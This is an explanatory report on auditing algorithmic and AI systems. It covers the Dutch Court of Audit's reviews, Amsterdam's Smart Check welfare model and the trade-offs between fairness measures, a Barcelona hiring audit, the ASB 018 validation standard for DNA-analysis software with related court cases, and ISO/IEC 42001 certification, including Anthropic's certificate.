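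The auditors asked each organisation to explain and document how it limited each risk. They used the documents and interviews to rate every control as effective, partly effective or ineffective, and then rated the remaining risk. If a control was ineffective, they rated the remaining risk as high unless the context or another measure made up for it. An algorithm failed if a high risk remained on any of the main elements.

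This was a control check that relied mostly on asking staff and inspecting documents, which are not the strongest forms of evidence. The auditors could also inspect most of the models and broadly explain how they worked.

The three algorithms that passed were technically simple. One helps decide whether people are medically fit to drive, one matches traffic fines to addresses, and one alerts municipalities to welfare payments that may need checking. Three others, which handle housing benefit, state pensions and business support during the pandemic, failed mainly on IT management. The algorithms of the police, the migration directorate and the National Office for Identity Data had several kinds of shortcoming. The Court deliberately chose algorithms that it thought risky, so the six failures out of nine can't be used to estimate the failure rate across the whole government. It also left out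 pilots, so it would not have audited a system like Amsterdam's.

The identity office uses a supplier's software to judge the quality of passport photographs. Its contract contained no clear agreements about the algorithm, and the office did not know which variables the software used. The Court warned that the software might reject photographs of people of some nationalities more often, but did not find that this happened. An outcome test could have helped settle this without the supplier's code, by submitting comparable photographs of people from different groups and counting the rejections.

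The same caution applies to the police system that predicts where and when crime is likely. It learns from historical data, which may reflect heavier policing of some neighbourhoods, and the police did not check for bias. The Court could not rule out bias in such systems, but the lack of a check does not show that they are biased.

After requesting assessments from the departments' information and privacy officers, the state secretary for digitisation was satisfied that the six algorithms could stay in use while the organisations fixed the problems. Several organisations disputed the findings. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) describes the responses of the police and the migration service as particularly worrying.

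The Court has continued this work and examines three algorithms in each annual audit, according to a state secretary's letter to parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2025). For its report *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (Algemene Rekenkamer), it also surveyed 70 government organisations about their use of AI. They were using or had tested 433 systems, according to DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024). About half of these systems lacked a proper risk assessment, and only 5 per cent were in the official register of algorithms.

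### How Smart Check selected applications

Amsterdam began designing its model, Smart Check, in 2019. That year, the public learned that the national government had used an algorithm to build risk profiles of parents who received childcare benefits. Officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

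Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, examined Smart Check together with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reproduces their story. The city gave the reporters several versions of the model, but data protection law barred it from sharing applicants' records. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the reporters sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned totals for each group.

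This gave the reporters access to more than outputs, though they had to trust the city's figures. They saw no sign of manipulation, and the results largely matched the city's internal reports. However, the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier data.

Amsterdam caseworkers screen each welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. Smart Check was supposed to take over the screening, flag fewer people and find a larger share of applications with errors. The city expected to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

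The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that calculates a contribution from each piece of information and adds them up. Staff can see, for instance, how much an applicant's assets raised the score. Smart Check used 15 pieces of information, including past benefits and the number of addresses on file, and flagged applications that scored above 0.56. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid substitutes for them such as postcodes. Such a model can still be unfair because the information it uses may be distributed differently between groups.

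The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, so it could learn the caseworkers' biases along with their knowledge. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation. The training data also differed sharply from ordinary cases, since more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas the caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of beneficiaries.

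### Choosing a measure of fairness

To test for bias, the city had to decide which errors to compare. The figures below are for the original model.

| Measure | Question | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | What share of the group does the model flag? | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate | What share of the flagged people did not need investigation? | 39.60% | 33.33% |
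| False positive share | What share of the whole group does the model flag wrongly? | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | What share of the people who did not need investigation does the model flag? | 25.86% | 43.88% |

The model looks harsher on Dutch applicants when judged by the false discovery rate, but harsher on non-Dutch applicants by the other three measures. The city chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It rejected the false discovery rate as too narrowly focused on the model's efficiency.

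The city's measure also has a weakness, because it divides the number of wrong flags by everyone in the group, including people who did need investigation. Suppose the model wrongly flags 10 per cent of each of two groups, but 20 per cent of the first group and 40 per cent of the second need investigation. Among people who do not need it, the model wrongly flags 12.5 per cent (10/80) in the first group and 16.7 per cent (10/60) in the second.

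Conflicts of this kind are mathematical. In 2017 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published a formula that links the error rates within a group:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- **p** is the base rate, the share of the group whose applications need investigation.
- **PPV**, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged applications that need investigation. It equals 1 minus the false discovery rate.
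- **FNR**, the false negative rate, is the share of applications needing investigation that the model misses.
- **FPR**, the false positive rate, is the share of applications not needing investigation that the model flags.

Suppose a model has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In a group with a base rate of 20 per cent, 200 people need investigation and the model flags 140 of them. These make up 60 per cent of its flags, so it flags about 233 people in total, 93 of them wrongly. The other 800 people do not need investigation, so the false positive rate is 93/800, or about 12 per cent.

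In a group with a base rate of 40 per cent, the model catches 280 of 400 cases and flags about 467 people, 187 of them wrongly. The false positive rate is 187/600, or about 31 per cent. The flags are equally reliable in both groups, and the model misses the same share of cases, but people with nothing wrong in their applications face very different risks of being flagged. To equalise those risks, the developers would have to accept less reliable flags for one group or miss a different share of cases in each group.

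Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result for risk scores in 2016. If base rates differ between groups and prediction is imperfect, a risk score cannot meet all three of these conditions: a given score corresponds to the same likelihood of the outcome in every group, people who have the outcome receive the same average score in every group, and people who do not have it also receive the same average score in every group.

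Chouldechova's formula rules out equality on all three measures at once, except in special cases such as a model that never flags anyone wrongly. It does not support Lighthouse Reports' stronger claim that narrowing the gap in false positive rates is mathematically guaranteed to widen a gap on another measure, because a more accurate model can narrow several gaps together.

The formula also takes the base rates as given. The figures for the original model imply that about 47 per cent of the Dutch applicants and 60 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants in the data needed investigation. Those rates depend on the judgement of city staff, so bias could account for part of the difference.

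### Reweighting, reviews and objections

The city ran the original model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts re-examine those it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Measured by false positive share, the model was about 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

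The city also measured its caseworkers' errors and compared them with the model's, which developers rarely do. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the opposite of the model's pattern.

To correct the model, the developers reweighted its training data. Among past cases that had needed investigation, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among cases that had not, they did the opposite. Nationality was not an input, but the model could still learn to link non-Western applicants' characteristics with suspicion, and the reweighting weakened that link.

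In tests, the two groups then had almost the same false positive share. But the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew, as did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants. The reporters discovered the problem for parents; the city had not included parenthood in its bias analysis.

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte each reviewed and approved the project. The city also carried out data protection and human rights assessments. According to *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the national Algorithm Register, the city also relied on the Court of Audit's framework.

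The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients, advocates and others who represent welfare clients, opposed the project. The city first presented Smart Check to it in autumn 2021. Members persuaded the developers to use fewer variables and to drop age, but in March 2022, before the first bias results, the council called for an end to the experiment. It wrote that the project affected citizens' fundamental rights, and that the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. (The model looked for incorrect applications, which include honest mistakes.)

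Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected that reweighting by nationality could leave bias against people with certain combinations of characteristics. For example, the model might treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women. The city went ahead, and told the elected city council about the project only in March 2023, the month it had planned to start the pilot.

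### The live pilot

Smart Check processed nearly 1,600 applications in the pilot, this time with real consequences for the people it flagged. Lighthouse Reports says the pilot ran from June to August 2023, while the Algorithm Register lists April to July. The model flagged more applications than the caseworkers had and was no better at finding those that deserved investigation.

The direction of the bias had also reversed. Women were 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants. The conflict between fairness measures does not explain this reversal, because the model was now failing on the measure the city had chosen.

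The share of applications that need investigation is a plausible explanation for the excess of flags. Suppose a model catches 70 per cent of the cases needing investigation and wrongly flags 12 per cent of the others. If half of all applications need investigation, about 85 per cent of its flags will be correct. If 7 per cent do, only about 31 per cent will be. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the city set its threshold too low and could easily have raised it, but finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

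Some of the gap between women and men could be due to chance. If the pilot had covered 800 women and 800 men, and the model had wrongly flagged 12.2 per cent of the women and 10 per cent of the men, the z-score would be only about 1.4. If wrong flags were twice as common in both groups, the z-score would be about 2.1, just above the usual significance threshold of 1.96.

The city stopped the pilot without waiting for more data. Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for social affairs in the city government, told the city council of his decision in late November 2023. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" state that the model was not discriminating. He and others on the team wanted perhaps another 12 months to refine the model. The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

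The city last changed its public entry for the project in the Algorithm Register in September 2025, nearly two years after the decision. The entry correctly lists the model as "out of use", but still states that it treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and selects applications better than staff do. The pilot contradicted both claims, which the entry does not mention.

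### Whether the safeguards worked

The safeguards arguably worked, because the city tested the model on real applications, found it biased and ineffective, and stopped before expanding its use. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, regrets only that the city returned to caseworkers whose decisions its own analysis had found biased. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

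This reading credits too many of the safeguards. None of the impact assessments or outside reviews stopped the project, and the early bias tests appeared to show that reweighting had solved the problem. The live pilot exposed the failure, but only by subjecting applicants to investigations that might be unjustified. Stopping the project also depended on an official who was willing to end it when its managers wanted to continue.

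De Zwart and the Participation Council, both critics of the project, thought the city should not have used past behaviour to decide which welfare applicants to suspect, however evenly the model spread its errors. Elisabeth IJmker, a city councillor, argued that the many protocols obscured political questions, such as when profiling is justified. De Zwart suggested building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied.

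The Court of Audit's framework touches on these objections. *Algoritmes getoetst* includes questions on whether the organisation has considered proportionality and whether a less intrusive method would do, and on whether stakeholders took part in development. Amsterdam could have answered yes to the question about stakeholders even though the Participation Council rejected the project, because it covers their involvement, not their consent. An auditor can establish that officials considered an objection, but whether they were right to overrule it is a political judgement.

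### Following the whole decision in Barcelona

Amsterdam's bias tests measured whom the model flagged, but an applicant's outcome also depended on the investigators and the official who made the final decision. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026), published in August by an auditor from the firm Eticas.ai, follows a hiring process through all its stages at Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency. The agency uses a commercial platform, TalentClue, to find candidates for employers. The data cover about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings between September 2017 and September 2022.

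The process has seven stages. An employer submits a vacancy, the agency assigns it to an analyst, and the analyst turns the requirements into keywords and filters. The analyst then searches the platform, which returns matching profiles, and draws up a shortlist. The employer interviews candidates and decides.

Women made up 51.5 per cent of registered candidates and 49.8 per cent of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But for full-time jobs the agency shortlisted 9.00 per cent of women and 11.87 per cent of men, an impact ratio of 0.76. The ratio was 1.03 for part-time jobs and 0.79 for jobs paying between €15,000 and €24,000.

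The overall result hid differences between types of job, as the pooled figures for the pymetrics software did. It was also based on incomplete data, because the agency does not systematically record what happens after it sends a shortlist.

Comparing the stages also suggests where women drop out. In real estate and architecture, women made up 27.0 per cent of the candidates the platform matched to vacancies but only 14.6 per cent of those shortlisted. A test of the platform's matching alone would have missed this drop in women's share. The platform may still have contributed to it, because it also ranks the profiles that analysts read.

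Galdón-Clavell could not separate the effects of the platform, the analysts and the pool of candidates. The data lacked candidates' qualifications, skills and experience, and 24 per cent of records did not give a gender. Even the agency had no access to TalentClue's matching method. People aged 55 and over make up 15.6 per cent of the city's labour force but were absent from the data. They may have been excluded, never registered, or removed when someone cleaned the dataset.

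The results also varied by year. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, while the overall rate fell from about 18 to 9 per cent. If each overall rate lay midway between the rates for men and women, the impact ratio rose from roughly 0.69 to 0.87, so the lower overall rate does not fully explain the smaller gap. Galdón-Clavell recommends continuous monitoring, a service that firms like hers could sell, because results can change from year to year.

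Some of the remaining uncertainty exists because Barcelona Activa doesn't record which filters and keywords analysts use in TalentClue, or why they leave someone off a shortlist. TalentClue lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, so without these records an auditor cannot tell whether an analyst excluded women from a search or considered them and preferred other candidates.

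## DNA-analysis software: audits that meet the standard and miss its purpose

New York's hiring law prescribes a calculation but no pass mark. ASB 018, a US standard for testing DNA-analysis software, leaves even the calculation largely to the forensic laboratory that runs the test. In 2026 researchers examined five laboratory audits of one such program, STRmix. They could read all five as compliant, but no laboratory responded to the errors it found by limiting the kinds of DNA sample it would analyze with the software.

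### What the software calculates

A swab from a gun or a door handle often holds DNA from several people. Laboratories examine it at a set of standard locations on the genome, called loci. A person has at most two versions, or alleles, at each locus, and each allele appears as a peak on a chart. Six peaks at one locus point to at least three people. But the count is unreliable because the equipment can produce false peaks or miss alleles when there is little DNA, and two people who share an allele produce a single peak for it.

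Probabilistic genotyping software interprets mixtures that are too complex to compare by hand. The analyst enters the data from the swab, the suspect's DNA profile and an estimate of how many people contributed. The software weighs the combinations of profiles that could have produced the peaks and returns a likelihood ratio, which compares two explanations of the same result:

LR = P(result if the suspect contributed) / P(result if an unknown person contributed instead)

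For example, a bloodstain from one person might have two alleles at a locus that occur at frequencies of 10 and 20 per cent in the population, and the suspect might have both. The probability of this result is 1 if the blood is his and 2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.04 if it came from an unrelated person, so the likelihood ratio is 1/0.04 = 25. If two more independent loci also give 25, the combined ratio is 25³, or 15,625. Laboratories test many more loci than this, which is how ratios reach the millions or trillions.

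A ratio of 15,625 is the factor by which the test raises the odds that the blood is the suspect's, not the odds themselves. If 100,000 other people were each as likely as the suspect to have left it, the odds were 1 to 100,000 before the test and are 15,625 to 100,000 after it, a probability of about 14 per cent. Even a correct match does not show how the DNA got there.

### The standard and its use in court

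The Standards Board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences published its *Standard for Validation of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems* (ASB 018) in 2020. Under the standard, the developer or another laboratory first tests the software in general. Each laboratory must then complete an internal validation study, using DNA samples of known composition, before it uses the software in criminal cases.

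The internal study must "address" four properties. Accuracy is whether the software calculates the ratio correctly in simple cases that another method can check. Sensitivity is whether it supports the presence of people who contributed, and specificity is whether it supports the absence of people who did not. Precision is how much the ratio varies when the analyst runs the same data again.

One purpose of the study is to establish an operational range, meaning the kinds of sample for which the laboratory has shown acceptable performance. A laboratory that has tested mixtures from up to four people has no basis for using the software on mixtures from five. AAFS's *Factsheet for ANSI/ASB Standard 018* describes this range as the reason for validating the software.

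The study is close to a first-party audit because the laboratory tests its own use of the software, although someone else wrote the program. The laboratory's DNA technical leader approves the documents that demonstrate conformance with ASB 018.

Before a trial, a judge may hold a hearing on whether the software's result is reliable enough for a jury to hear. Federal judges consider, among other things, error rates, peer review and whether standards govern the method. In the government's case against Hunter Anderson for illegally possessing a gun, a rival program called TrueAllele produced a ratio of 11.5 trillion. The trial judge ruled the result admissible and counted compliance with ASB 018 in its favour.

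An appeals court upheld that ruling in March 2026. According to Bove (2026), in *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*, the government had offered a written summary of compliance from Cybergenetics, which makes TrueAllele and ran the analysis. Anderson disputed parts of the summary, and the court held that this dispute should be settled by cross-examination at trial. There was no trial because he had pleaded guilty. Besides compliance, the court's reasons included 42 validation studies and a low reported error rate.

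Other judges give less weight to such assurances. King (2024), in *State of Minnesota vs. Exavier Lloyd Porter*, wrote that accreditation audits check whether a laboratory followed minimum standards and do not ensure that each test is reliable or that the validation was rigorous. She compared the standards to hygiene rules for restaurants, which have no bearing on the quality of the food. The defence's expert in that case had turned ASB 018 into a checklist and used it to criticise the state laboratory's validation, so the standard can also help people who challenge the software.

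### Five audit reports

In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) tested how much the standard demands. They looked for validation reports in a voluntary public repository run by an association of crime laboratory directors. They estimated that about 100 US laboratories had such a report for STRmix, but the repository held only five. Two came from the New York City Office of Chief Medical Examiner, which completed its *Internal Validation of STRmix™ v2.7 for Fusion 5C/3500xL Data* in 2021 and the other report earlier. The remaining three came from Colorado, Palm Beach County and Maryland. The five reports total more than 280 pages and cover 2016 to 2024.

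The researchers extracted every statement in ASB 018 that used "shall", the standard's word for a mandatory provision, and kept those that apply to internal validation. They interpreted ambiguous wording as permissively as possible. The first author then searched each report for a passage that could satisfy each requirement, and found one every time. The researchers also coded the standard and its factsheet for their goals at five stages of an audit, and compared these goals with what the laboratories reported doing.

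The study's permissive method made a finding of compliance likely. The researchers treated some requirements as met simply because a report existed, and they counted a test with at least two samples as "sufficient studies". Their result shows what the standard's wording allows, but an accreditor might be stricter, as at least one laboratory system was. The Texas Forensic Science Commission's *OSAC Registry Standard Details* lists state police laboratories as only partly implementing ASB 018 until May 2025, with documentation among the missing provisions. Two of the study's five authors regularly testify as experts on such software, and one of them, Dan Krane, was the defence's expert in a case described below.

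### The gap at each stage

In casework, an analyst who misjudges the number of contributors can spoil the result, so a realistic test has to include such mistakes. But Palm Beach and Maryland gave the software the true number when they measured sensitivity and specificity. New York's 2021 study used estimates. Its analysts underestimated the number for 25 of 40 five-person mixtures, and the software missed a true contributor in some of these mixtures.

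ASB 018 permits both approaches because it covers performance and user inputs separately. Laboratories must "address" sensitivity and specificity and "consider" the effect of a wrong number of contributors. They can meet the second requirement by changing the number and noting whether the ratio goes up or down, without measuring how often their analysts' mistakes produce a wrong answer. The standard also defines the system as software, or software and hardware, which leaves out the analyst.

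An auditor needs to know what would count as a failure before seeing the results. Maryland reported false positive rates of up to 1.3 per cent and false negative rates of up to 16 per cent. It concluded that the software had performed "as expected", but the report never gave the rates the laboratory expected. ASB 018's definition of validation mentions "predetermined specifications", but the standard does not require laboratories to write any down.

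To test precision, Maryland ran a single four-person sample repeatedly, while New York's 2021 study used eight samples with two to five contributors. Testing one sample cannot show whether precision differs between kinds of mixture. Both choices could comply, because the standard calls for "sufficient" studies, states that it sets no minimum number, and does not require laboratories to justify the number they choose.

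After several false negatives, Colorado advised its analysts to "exhibit caution" in such situations, which leaves them free to use the software on the next sample of the same kind. Some laboratories decided to report ratios near 1 as inconclusive, but a false ratio in the millions could still reach a jury. The standard repeatedly refers to "limitations" without defining the term or requiring laboratories to state any. The factsheet explains the term, but assessors judge laboratories against the standard.

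**Communication.** New York's earlier report plotted the likelihood ratios of people who had not contributed to the samples. Several were false positives, but the report did not give their exact values, so an outsider could not check how serious they were. ASB 018 requires laboratories to document and retain their studies, but uses weaker wording for outside scrutiny. It is "incumbent upon" laboratories to keep results for third parties, and they "should" document those results well enough for others to reproduce the tests. The standard's foreword explains that "should" marks a recommendation.

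ASB 018 also leaves unclear who must do the testing. It requires "the laboratory" to validate the system, but Jin and colleagues could not tell from the text whether reviewing a developer's summary would be enough. The Colorado report opens with a memo stating that ESR, the New Zealand institute that helped develop STRmix, had submitted the summary and data files.

### A requirement that a laboratory could fail

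At present, a laboratory "shall also consider the effect of overestimating and underestimating the number of contributors". An auditor could hardly fail anyone on this, since a paragraph of discussion counts as consideration. A stricter version might read:

> Before testing, the laboratory shall record which types of sample it intends to analyse, what likelihood ratio counts as an error, and the highest false positive and false negative rates it will accept for each type. Its own analysts shall estimate the number of contributors without knowing the true number, and the laboratory shall calculate the error rates using those estimates. It shall not use the software in casework on any type of sample for which the upper 95 per cent confidence limit of either rate exceeds the recorded maximum.

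Suppose a laboratory sets a maximum false negative rate of 5 per cent and then finds a rate of 16 per cent for five-person mixtures. It must stop using the software on those mixtures, and an auditor who finds a later five-person case in its files can fail the laboratory.

The confidence limit also replaces the word "sufficient" with a number. A laboratory that saw no errors would need 59 independent test results to bring the upper limit below 5 per cent, because 0.95 to the power of 59 is just under 0.05. With 17 results, one for each five-person mixture in Maryland's sensitivity and specificity tests, the limit would be about 16 per cent.

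The standard's wording is flexible for good reasons. Laboratories have different equipment and receive different samples, and the standard's annex states that their approaches "will vary". A small laboratory that analyses only two-person mixtures should not have to test five-person ones, and a single error limit for all laboratories might be arbitrary. Few laboratories might adopt a standard that does not suit their work.

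Jin and colleagues reply that the standard can leave the range of samples and the performance threshold up to each laboratory, but should require each one to choose and state its own. A laboratory could still pick a lenient threshold, but judges and defence lawyers could then see it and object. The researchers also want defence lawyers and independent scientists to help write such standards, because the laboratories that use the standards have an interest in keeping them loose.

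The standard's flexibility may also have let laboratories carry on as before. Three of the five reports predate ASB 018 and a fourth does not mention it, yet all four could pass. The final text only advises laboratories to review their earlier validations. During drafting, a reviewer quoted in the AAFS Standards Board's *Approval of ASB 018* (2018) complained that similar wording did not make the standard retroactive.

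### When validation limits kept evidence out

Despite these weaknesses, validation studies have led courts to exclude DNA evidence. STRmix's *the People of the State of New York versus Oral Nicholas Hillary* reports that a New York judge barred STRmix results in 2016 because the state police laboratory had not validated the software internally and the analysis used settings from other laboratories. In *United States v. Williams* (2019), Judge Orrick excluded a result from the program Bullet. The laboratory had validated the program for at most four contributors, and the laboratory's analyst could not reliably conclude that the sample had only four.

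A San Diego case depended on the same question. Police had found a gun in a car carrying Francisco Ortiz and three other people. The police laboratory's analyst estimated that the gun had five people's DNA on it, and STRmix returned a ratio of 542 million for Ortiz. Additional studies by the City of San Diego (2016) had extended the laboratory's range to mixtures of five people, but the laboratory had never validated the software for six.

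In *United States of America v. Francisco Ortiz*, Curiel (2024) excluded the result because there was a significant likelihood that the sample held DNA from at least six people. Krane had counted twelve peaks at several loci, though the analyst dismissed two as artefacts. The sample was also smaller than recommended, so some alleles might not have appeared. Nobody had told the analyst that two of the passengers were mother and daughter, who necessarily share alleles.

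Prosecutors argued that a wrong count would only make STRmix more cautious. Curiel replied that no study had tested this for six-person mixtures, and noted that the laboratory's own manual classed such samples as unsuitable for comparison. Some of the limits missing from the five audit reports may likewise appear in other laboratory documents.

San Diego's limit was clear enough for a judge to apply, but it did not ensure good performance. In the laboratory's 2016 validation, the analyst misjudged the number of contributors in 45 per cent of the five-person mixtures, yet the laboratory still approved the software for mixtures of five. It seems to have set the limit by what it had tested and what its computers could handle.

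Limiting the number of contributors also does not solve the problem of relatives, whose shared alleles make false positives more likely. Colorado and Maryland had built test mixtures from relatives, but the other three reports mentioned only "varying" amounts of allele sharing. In March 2025 a federal judge in New York excluded DNA evidence from a comforter that six biological relatives had used. *United States v. Tyler Scott Johnston*, a summary by Hausman, Pollock and colleagues of their brief supporting the defendant, reports that the judge cited gaps in the laboratory's capability and the government's failure to give it the necessary facts. She also found the evidence irrelevant, because nobody disputed that the defendant's DNA was on his own comforter. The government appealed.

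## ISO/IEC 42001 certificates: checking an organisation's controls

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It applies to any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI, whereas ASB 018 covers one kind of software in one kind of laboratory. An auditor who certifies a company to ISO/IEC 42001 examines how its staff manage AI, for example who assesses the risks and who approves a release, but does not have to test any model.

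### What the standard requires

An AI management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organisation controls its work with AI. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024) reproduces ISO/IEC 42001 without changes. To meet the standard, an organisation must define which activities the system covers, adopt an AI policy, and assess risks and impacts.

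For the risk assessment, the organisation decides what level of risk is acceptable, identifies what could go wrong and estimates the likelihood and consequences. For the impact assessment, it works out how an AI system's intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and society. It must repeat both assessments at planned intervals and when it plans significant changes.

The organisation then chooses controls to reduce the risks and compares them with the 38 in the standard's Annex A. It may omit listed controls or add its own, but it must explain its choices in a document called the statement of applicability. A bank that buys its lending software might omit some controls on developing AI systems. Managers must approve the plan and accept any remaining risk.

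Like the DNA-software standard, ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum error rate. A bank could decide that wrongly refusing 10 per cent of creditworthy applicants is acceptable, document its reasons and still obtain a certificate.

One of the listed controls requires the organisation to decide when its AI systems should keep event logs, which they must do at least while in use. The accompanying guidance suggests recording the date and time of each use, the data processed and any outputs outside the intended range. It sets no fixed retention period, so a bank that deleted its logs after a month might comply.

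Another control requires the organisation to give users "the necessary information". The guidance mentions the system's purpose, its accuracy, when to override it and the fact that it is AI. But the users of lending software are the bank's staff, not loan applicants. For applicants and other interested parties, a separate control requires the bank only to determine and document what it must report.

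Other controls cover how staff can report concerns, what tests a system must pass and where its data came from. Organisations need not justify departing from the guidance on implementing the controls. If a bank's statement of applicability includes the logging control, an auditor can therefore insist that the bank keep logs, but not that the logs contain every entry the guidance suggests.

### From document review to certificate

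Certifiers follow the same general standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, for every type of management system. The *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board, NABCB, lists that standard's clauses alongside the additional clauses for AI.

Before the audit, the certifier asks whether the company will withhold anything confidential, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier needs that material to do an adequate audit, the audit cannot take place until the two sides agree on access.

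In stage 1, the auditors review documents such as the AI policy and the risk assessment. They report any problems that could count against the company later, so it has time to fix them. In stage 2, they visit the company, sometimes doing part of the work by video link, to check whether staff follow the procedures. They must interview people, observe work and inspect records. They may use other methods too, but the rules do not require them to perform a control again themselves, which the PCAOB ranks as the strongest method.

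Auditors call a failure to meet a requirement a nonconformity. It is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and otherwise minor. One unsigned impact assessment might be minor, but having no impact assessments would be major. Before issuing a certificate, the certifier must verify that the company has corrected any major nonconformities. For minor ones, the certifier only has to accept the company's plan to correct them. The people who decide whether to grant the certificate must not have carried out the audit.

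The certificate lasts three years. Auditors return at least once a year for a surveillance audit, which covers only part of the system, and carry out a recertification audit before the certificate expires. The company receives a written report after each audit, but the certifier must keep the details confidential, so the public usually sees only the certificate. According to the checklist, a certification audit "is not a legal compliance audit".

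### Who checks the certifier

An accreditation body assesses whether a certifier is competent and impartial. NABCB does this in India, and the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) does it in the United States. Accreditation is voluntary in many markets, so a certificate may come from a certifier that no accreditation body has assessed.

In July 2025, ISO published ISO/IEC 42006, which adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules for certifiers. ISO (2025) presents it as a way to make these audits more consistent and credible. According to NABCB, its main requirements are:

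- **Independence.** The certifier may not advise its clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It may not carry out their internal audits or outsource the certification audit.
- **Competence.** Each auditor needs four years of work in information technology or data protection, at least one year of work related to AI systems, 24 hours of training and experience of auditing management systems. The team must collectively know all 38 controls.
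- **Time.** The certifier must calculate the length of the audit by a set method and may not shorten it.
- **The certificate.** It must identify the version of the statement of applicability and state that it does not authorise the company to label its products as certified.

One year of AI experience is not much for judging a leading developer's risk assessment, although the team may bring in technical experts. The client also chooses and pays the certifier, an arrangement that has caused disputes about auditors' independence in other AI audits.

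### Checking 25 model releases

Stage 2 auditors check whether a company follows its own procedures. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't require an impact assessment for every model release, but if a developer's own procedure requires a senior manager to sign one before each release, that rule becomes an audit criterion.

The auditor first tests the control's design by asking whether the manager has the authority to stop a release and whether engineers could publish a model without the manager's signature. To test whether the control works in practice, the auditor needs a complete list of the year's releases. The best source is the system that publishes the models, because a list from the compliance team may leave out releases that bypassed that team.

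The auditor then defines a failure as a missing assessment, a missing signature, a signature dated after the release, or an assessment of a different version. The auditor draws 25 releases at random, looks up the assessment for each, compares the dates with the system's records, and finds that all 25 pass.

Let *q* be the true share of releases that fail. The chance that 25 random releases all pass is (1 − *q*)^25. The upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is the value of *q* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

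*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/25) ≈ 0.113

The true failure rate could therefore be as high as about 11 per cent. With 60 releases and no failures, the limit falls to about 5 per cent. If 5 per cent of all releases lacked a valid assessment, a random sample of 25 would include none of them about 28 per cent of the time.

The formula assumes that the company made many more releases than the auditor sampled. If it made only 40 and a random sample of 25 had no failures, the auditor could conclude with the same confidence that no more than two of the 40 fail. With so few releases left, the auditor could reasonably check the other 15 too.

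The calculation also requires a random sample. If the company picks the sample, it can hide almost any failure rate. A company with 200 releases and 80 missing assessments could supply 25 complete files, which would prove only that those 25 exist. An auditor who picks the riskiest releases may find more problems than a random sample would, but can't use the formula to estimate the overall failure rate.

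The certification rules call for "appropriate sampling", but the clauses that NABCB reproduces do not require the sample to be random. Auditors also agree the dates of their visit with the company in advance, which gives it time to fill gaps in its files. They must tell the company that sampling introduces uncertainty, but the certificate does not have to state the sample size or the upper limit.

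As with the bank's review log, even a complete set of signatures would not show that the assessments were any good.

### Reading Anthropic's certificate

In January 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced that it had obtained accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certification "for our AI management system". The certificate, issued by the ANAB-accredited certifier Schellman, therefore covers Anthropic's management of AI, not its Claude models.

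Anthropic describes its ISO/IEC 42001 certification as independent validation that it has a comprehensive framework for identifying, assessing and reducing risks. It lists "rigorous testing and monitoring" among the framework's elements. An auditor can confirm that a company has testing procedures and follows them, but this does not show that the tests would detect a dangerous ability.

The announcement does not name the products, offices or teams that the certificate covers, and refers readers to the company's Trust Center for the certificate itself. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) shows that Anthropic has a certificate but not which activities Schellman examined.

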